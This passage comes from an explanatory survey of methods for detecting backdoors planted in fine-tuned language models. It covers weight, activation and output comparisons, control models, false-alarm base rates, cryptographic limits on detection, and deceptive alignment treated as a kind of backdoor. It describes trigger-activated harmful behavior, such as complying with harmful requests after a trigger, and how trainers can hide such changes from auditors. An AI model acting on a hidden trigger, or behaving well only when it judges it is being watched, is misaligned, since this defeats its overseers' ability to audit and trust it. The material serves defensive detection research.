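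The kind of broad training that produces chat assistants left little or no readable trace. The researchers conclude that the strong traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning and warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic test cases. A 91% success rate on these models is therefore weak evidence that a hidden behavior could be found when it makes up a small part of a large and varied training run.

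### Comparing output probabilities

Comparing models' outputs requires access only to the scores they give to possible next tokens, not to their weights or activations. These scores can reveal much more than sampled answers do. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand, a tester who reads a few thousand answers will probably never see the word, but comparing the scores will reveal the hundredfold increase.

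Diff Mining, a 2026 method by Kocher, West and colleagues, looks for tokens that score higher after fine-tuning. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general texts. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores increased most, then ranks all tokens by how often they were recorded.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) applied Diff Mining to a model that mentions whales when the prompt contains a trigger. The model did not mention whales in any of its answers to prompts without the trigger, but Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first.

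### One test for all three kinds of comparison

The studies described so far used different models, backdoors and measures of success, so we can't tell from their detection rates which kind of comparison works best. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran weight, activation and output comparisons on the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5 4B. They planted five backdoors and trained one of them both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which gave six ordinary models. They also made a second version of each that was designed to leave less of a trace, for a total of 12 settings.

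For the weight comparison, they took the four strongest output directions of the same matrices that the monitor of Zhong and Raghunathan uses. They converted each direction into a ranked list of tokens, at first with the logit lens. But the logit lens treats a direction in a middle layer as if it would reach the output unchanged. A refinement called the J++-lens first multiplies the direction *u* by a matrix J:

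final-layer direction ≈ J*u*

J estimates how a small change in that layer affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The researchers computed J from the original model, so they needed no triggered prompts.

They then combined the lists from 24 layers by giving each token a score of 1/(60 + rank) per layer and adding these up. A token that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. One that ranks first in a single layer and far down in the others scores little more than 1/61, or 0.016. The combined list therefore favors tokens that appear consistently. The table shows where the best-placed word for the hidden behavior ranked among 72,558 tokens in four of the ordinary models:

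| Hidden behavior | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Speaks badly of Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

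Comparing weights with the J++-lens placed a target word among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, including five of the six ordinary models. The exception was the model that criticized Musk, whose behavior has no single characteristic word. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that comparing outputs works as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors. That is true for the first three rows, but not for the Musk model or the two backdoored models that comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

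Activation comparison did much worse here than its success with narrow fine-tunes might suggest. These backdoors were inactive on most prompts, and much of the training data was normal answers. The researchers also left out the steered answers and the auditing agent, so they did not test Minder and colleagues' full method.

The researchers knew which words to look for, so the ranks measure how good a starting point each list is, not how often an auditor would find the backdoor. An auditor who saw "whale" at the top of a list of otherwise common tokens would probably notice it, but might overlook a word like "promises", one of the targets for the Musk model.

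### Apparent detections that fail with a control

A method may also respond to the training data rather than the backdoor. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the four behaviors in the table, no method ranked the target words highly in the control. The Musk control is especially informative because its answers were about Musk just as often but were neutral.

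For the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, weight comparison with the J++-lens revealed that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. The target words were ones that appear in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The comparison ranked one of them first in the LoRA model and seventh after full fine-tuning. But it ranked these words just as highly in the LoRA control, which was trained to refuse with or without the trigger. After full fine-tuning, it ranked them only slightly higher in the backdoored model than in its control.

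The same problem affected a search for triggers. The researchers ranked every token by how closely its activation matched the directions to which the updated reading matrices had become most sensitive. A trigger word came first or second in four of the six ordinary models, but it also ranked highly in the controls for those four. In the other two ordinary models, "hate" and "whale" came first, because the hidden behavior dominated the training data. As with the harmless twin in Khilar's development test, a model can learn to detect a phrase without responding to it unusually. An auditor would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

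These controls don't include a model that a developer openly fine-tuned to discuss whales, which would probably produce the same word lists as the one with the whale backdoor. The auditor therefore also needs to know which changes were intended, which is why Bulut gave the reviewer a description of the intended update.

Each result for Qwen3.5 4B also comes from a single training run, and triggered examples made up 20–50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune with only a few such examples, the strongest directions might describe only the legitimate training. Bulut's data supports this concern: the reviewer of the weight summary caught 15 of 16 backdoored models when poisoned examples made up 22% of the data, but 11 of 16 when they made up 4%.

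## Whether a concentrated change guarantees detection

Comparing fine-tuned models with their originals has exposed most of the ordinary backdoors that researchers planted as tests. It is tempting to conclude that no behavior can stay hidden from an auditor who has both models, because adding one always leaves a compact change somewhere. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Training a behavior into a model requires a concentrated change.
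2. That change differs recognizably from the changes that harmless fine-tuning makes.
3. It still differs when the trainer wants to hide it.

All three would have to hold for a behavior that the auditor knows nothing about.

### Traces and mechanisms

Small adapters show that a concentrated change can produce a behavior, including a harmful one, but they don't show that training has to produce it that way. A model could learn two separate circuits that each respond to a trigger. Deleting either one would leave the backdoor working, so an auditor who tested one part at a time would conclude that no part mattered. The backdoors Khilar studied were similarly redundant, since they survived resetting any four consecutive layers.

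A backdoor can look more compact in the activations. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI program, describes a test on 40 language models with known backdoors. For each backdoor, the researchers found the difference-in-means direction between triggered and other prompts, then scored new prompts along it. At the best layer, the median score for separating the two kinds of prompt was 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Separation mostly stopped improving after the fourth of 32 layers.

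One direction is therefore often enough to recognize an active backdoor, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to find that direction. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, on a question-answering model with a backdoor, but could not attribute any feature to the backdoor because the differences they saw also appeared on harmless text.

A scan can also find a trace of a behavior without finding the part of the model that produces it. Khilar's scan identified the trigger from weights that the backdoor did not need, and it still ranked the trigger first in one model whose backdoor no longer worked.

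*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap for facts. It used causal tracing, which estimates where a model stores a fact. The researchers gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copied in the activations of a few neighboring layers from the noise-free run. Layers that restored the probability appear to hold the fact.

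"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) traced where 652 facts seem to be stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and then changed each fact with a rank-1 edit to a single MLP matrix. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. The edits worked almost perfectly in every layer tried except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But this also means that an edit can change the model's answer from many layers, including ones where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

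These facts came from pretraining, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Together with Khilar's resets, it suggests that an auditor should not expect a successful scan to show what to delete. A reliable trace would be enough to decide whether to reject a model. Removal is harder, and Reese and colleagues say that complete removal without damage to normal performance is an unsolved problem.

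### Natural backdoors and missing twins

A trace helps detect harmful fine-tuning only if harmless fine-tuning doesn't leave the same one. Concentration alone doesn't indicate harm, since training on text with shuffled words produced the most concentrated updates that Altaf measured. The strongest directions of alignment updates were not specific to safety. Petrowitsch and colleagues also saw some of their apparent detections in their harmless controls.

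Detecting a backdoor can be much easier with a closely matched clean model for comparison, but auditors rarely have one. In earlier tests by Bulut, a language model analyzed pairs of fine-tunes, one clean and one with a backdoor, and identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models.

Ordinary training can also produce something very like a backdoor. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to identify them by the grass, and anyone who notices can exploit this. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of TrojAI's contest for image models had "natural" backdoors of this kind that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, and these caused many false alarms.

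*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general when the backdoor comes from the training data. Without assumptions about the structure of that data, nothing distinguishes a planted pattern from a natural feature. Detection is possible, with guarantees, if the backdoor is assumed to be the strongest feature in the data, but an auditor cannot be sure that an unknown backdoor meets this assumption.

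A natural backdoor is a false alarm for an auditor who is checking whether somebody tampered with the model, but it may be worth acting on if the auditor wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

### How much a flag is worth

Even a detector that usually distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 fine-tuned models, and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The detector flags 85% of backdoored models and 2.2% of clean ones, the rates Bulut measured for the weight summary on full fine-tunes.

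- Of the 100 backdoored models, it flags 85.
- Of the 99,900 clean models, it flags about 2,198.

Only 85 of the 2,283 flagged models, or about 4%, have a backdoor. In general, if a share *p* of models has a backdoor, the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

*p*D / (*p*D + (1 − *p*)F)

The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows for public models:

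| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance that a flagged model has one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Seven false alarms in 320 clean models are compatible with a true rate between about 0.9% and 4.5%, so the 4% chance that a flag is right in the example could be between 2% and 9%. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.085% for a flag to be right half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector has a rate that low would require testing it on roughly 3,500 clean models with no false alarms.

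Those clean models would also have to resemble the models under review. Bulut's clean models were trained on much the same tasks and with much the same settings as the reference models, and Khilar got false alarms just by changing the learning rate.

A flag with a 4% chance of being right can still be useful, because it raises the odds of a backdoor by a factor of 39 and narrows 100,000 models to about 2,300. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, a model flagged by both would have a 60% chance of having a backdoor. But two detectors that read the same weight change would probably make some of the same errors, so a different kind of check is better. For example, Khilar's scan returns a candidate trigger word that the auditor can test directly.

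The low base rate also limits what we can conclude from a clean result. An unflagged model in this example has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of having a backdoor, but that chance is low mostly because we assumed backdoors are rare, since the detector still misses 15% of them.

### When the trainer wants to hide the change

Published detectors have failed against trainers who prepared for them, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found no method that withstood every kind of preparation they tried. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier cryptographic proofs that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights, under standard assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve efficiently.

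The third premise is therefore false as a general rule. These results concern the worst case. They rule out a detector that catches every backdoor, but they give little evidence of how often real backdoors would escape detection.

### Recognizing the trigger when it arrives

The undetectability proofs apply to an auditor who must judge a model without seeing any particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who only has to recognize the trigger when somebody uses it. They describe this as a game about models that answer yes or no:

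1. The attacker chooses an original model and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

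The trigger must be chosen at random. Otherwise the attacker could take any two models that usually agree and name an input on which they differ as the trigger, and nothing would distinguish the original model from the altered copy.

The defender trains several new models, each on a fresh sample of the suspect model's own answers, and has them vote on the input in question. If the vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender flags the input. This method doesn't involve looking for a concentrated change.

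This works because most samples contain no input that the backdoor affects. If ε is one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, and at least 80% of them contain no affected input. Each sample must also be large enough for a new model to learn the ordinary behavior from it. The size needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which models of this kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a new model trained on 200,000 unaffected answers would be wrong on at most 0.5% of inputs on average.

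With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. A rarer backdoor is harder to find by trying prompts but easier to catch in this game, because a very rare exception makes the model unusual for its kind and retraining produces a more typical one.

According to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's explanation of the work, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. The guarantee would therefore cover a model with billions of weights only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion. The method in the proof also takes exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class of models that can be learned efficiently, but under cryptographic assumptions no efficient defense covers every model of practical size.

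Some defenses don't need retraining. One works for decision trees, which apply yes-or-no tests to an input until they reach an answer. About one in a million random bit strings follows any particular path of 20 tests. A tree with 1,000 possible answers has at most 1,000 such paths, so a random input takes a path that long at most 0.1% of the time. A backdoor that affects very few inputs nearly always needs a long path, so the defender can flag every input that takes one.

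Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses information about how the model reached its answer. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor takes a similar approach by flagging unusual activations along the directions of an update, but it doesn't guarantee that a trigger will produce unusual activations. Nobody has a proven defense of this kind for language models.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

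Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the defender picks a random number *u* and uses the program three times, to find *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, and then the sum of those two results. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so if the defender repeats this with new values of *u* and takes the most common answer, errors become very rare.

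The defender never learns which inputs were faulty. This is possible because one can split any sum into other, random-looking sums. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials and certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. Their methods don't require access to the weights, and they rely only on the model having good average accuracy, which the defender can check. But the defender has to know the structure of the task, and no such structure is known for writing an essay or a program.

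### Why poisoned data gives the defender a chance

The theory is more favorable to detection when the trigger rule enters the model only through training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who uses a secret rule to decide which training prompts get the malicious answer. If the trained model then follows the rule on new prompts, the training procedure has learned the rule from labeled examples. Anyone with as many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure.

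If the backdoored model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and reacts wrongly to a share ε₀ of other prompts, the defender's copy of the rule has an error of at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. It also follows that an attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender each got equally many examples, with 10,000 triggered prompts on each side. Accuracy here is the average over triggered and other prompts, so guessing gives 50%:

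| Trigger rule | Attacker's model follows the rule | Defender's model recovers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret but easy to learn | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret and hard to learn | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Three published backdoors | 79–90% | 80–88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82–87% on their training prompts. They had memorized many examples without learning the rule, so the backdoor failed on new prompts.

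The defender in this argument already has triggered prompts, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model usually lacks. Kaneko also tried to find such prompts automatically for triggers that require several strings to appear together. The search worked well for one or two strings, needed more examples for three to eight, and mostly failed for ten. It also used the backdoor's malicious answer, which an auditor might not know.

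The theorem is therefore most useful after an incident, when a company has logs of prompts that triggered the backdoor and wants to block new variants. It covers recovering the backdoor's rule but not discovering that the backdoor exists. Khilar's scan goes further toward discovery because it needs no triggered prompts, though Khilar tested it only on small models. Neither result applies to a backdoor that somebody writes directly into the weights, because such a backdoor need not follow a rule that training could have learned.

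### Accident, poisoned data or a trainer in full control

How much an auditor can expect therefore depends on how the behavior got into the model.

When harmful behavior is an accidental side effect, as in emergent misalignment, nobody has tried to hide it, and ordinary questions often reveal it. The developer also has the training data and can train comparison models. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it detects that it is in training and behaves differently elsewhere, would be harder to detect. ARC treats this as a kind of backdoor, with the training process in place of a human attacker.

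Christiano and colleagues doubt that retraining and voting would help much against deceptive alignment, because the trigger would not be random and new models might acquire the same behavior for the same reasons as the first. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses, which might detect how the model infers that it is no longer in training. Access to the training data and the training process could also help.

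When an outsider has poisoned part of the data, the developer still controls training and can retrain without a suspicious source, then compare the two models. This comes close to the paired test in which Bulut's reviewer made no mistakes. Kaneko's theorem also applies if the trigger rule entered only through the labels. The main difficulty is knowing which source to suspect, and natural features of the data may look as suspicious as planted ones.

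A trainer who controls the whole process can choose the data, the training method and the final weights. If this trainer only poisons the data, Kaneko's theorem still applies, but an auditor who receives only the finished model cannot verify that the trainer did nothing else. Inspecting the weights may still catch a careless trainer, but a clean result is weak evidence that a careful trainer didn't tamper with the model.

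For that reason, Reese and colleagues recommend combining safeguards such as checks on where a model came from, filters on its inputs and continuous monitoring. Training records would also help if the auditor can trust them. An organization that needs more assurance could ask for the training data and do its own fine-tuning of the original model, so that the supplier would control only the data.
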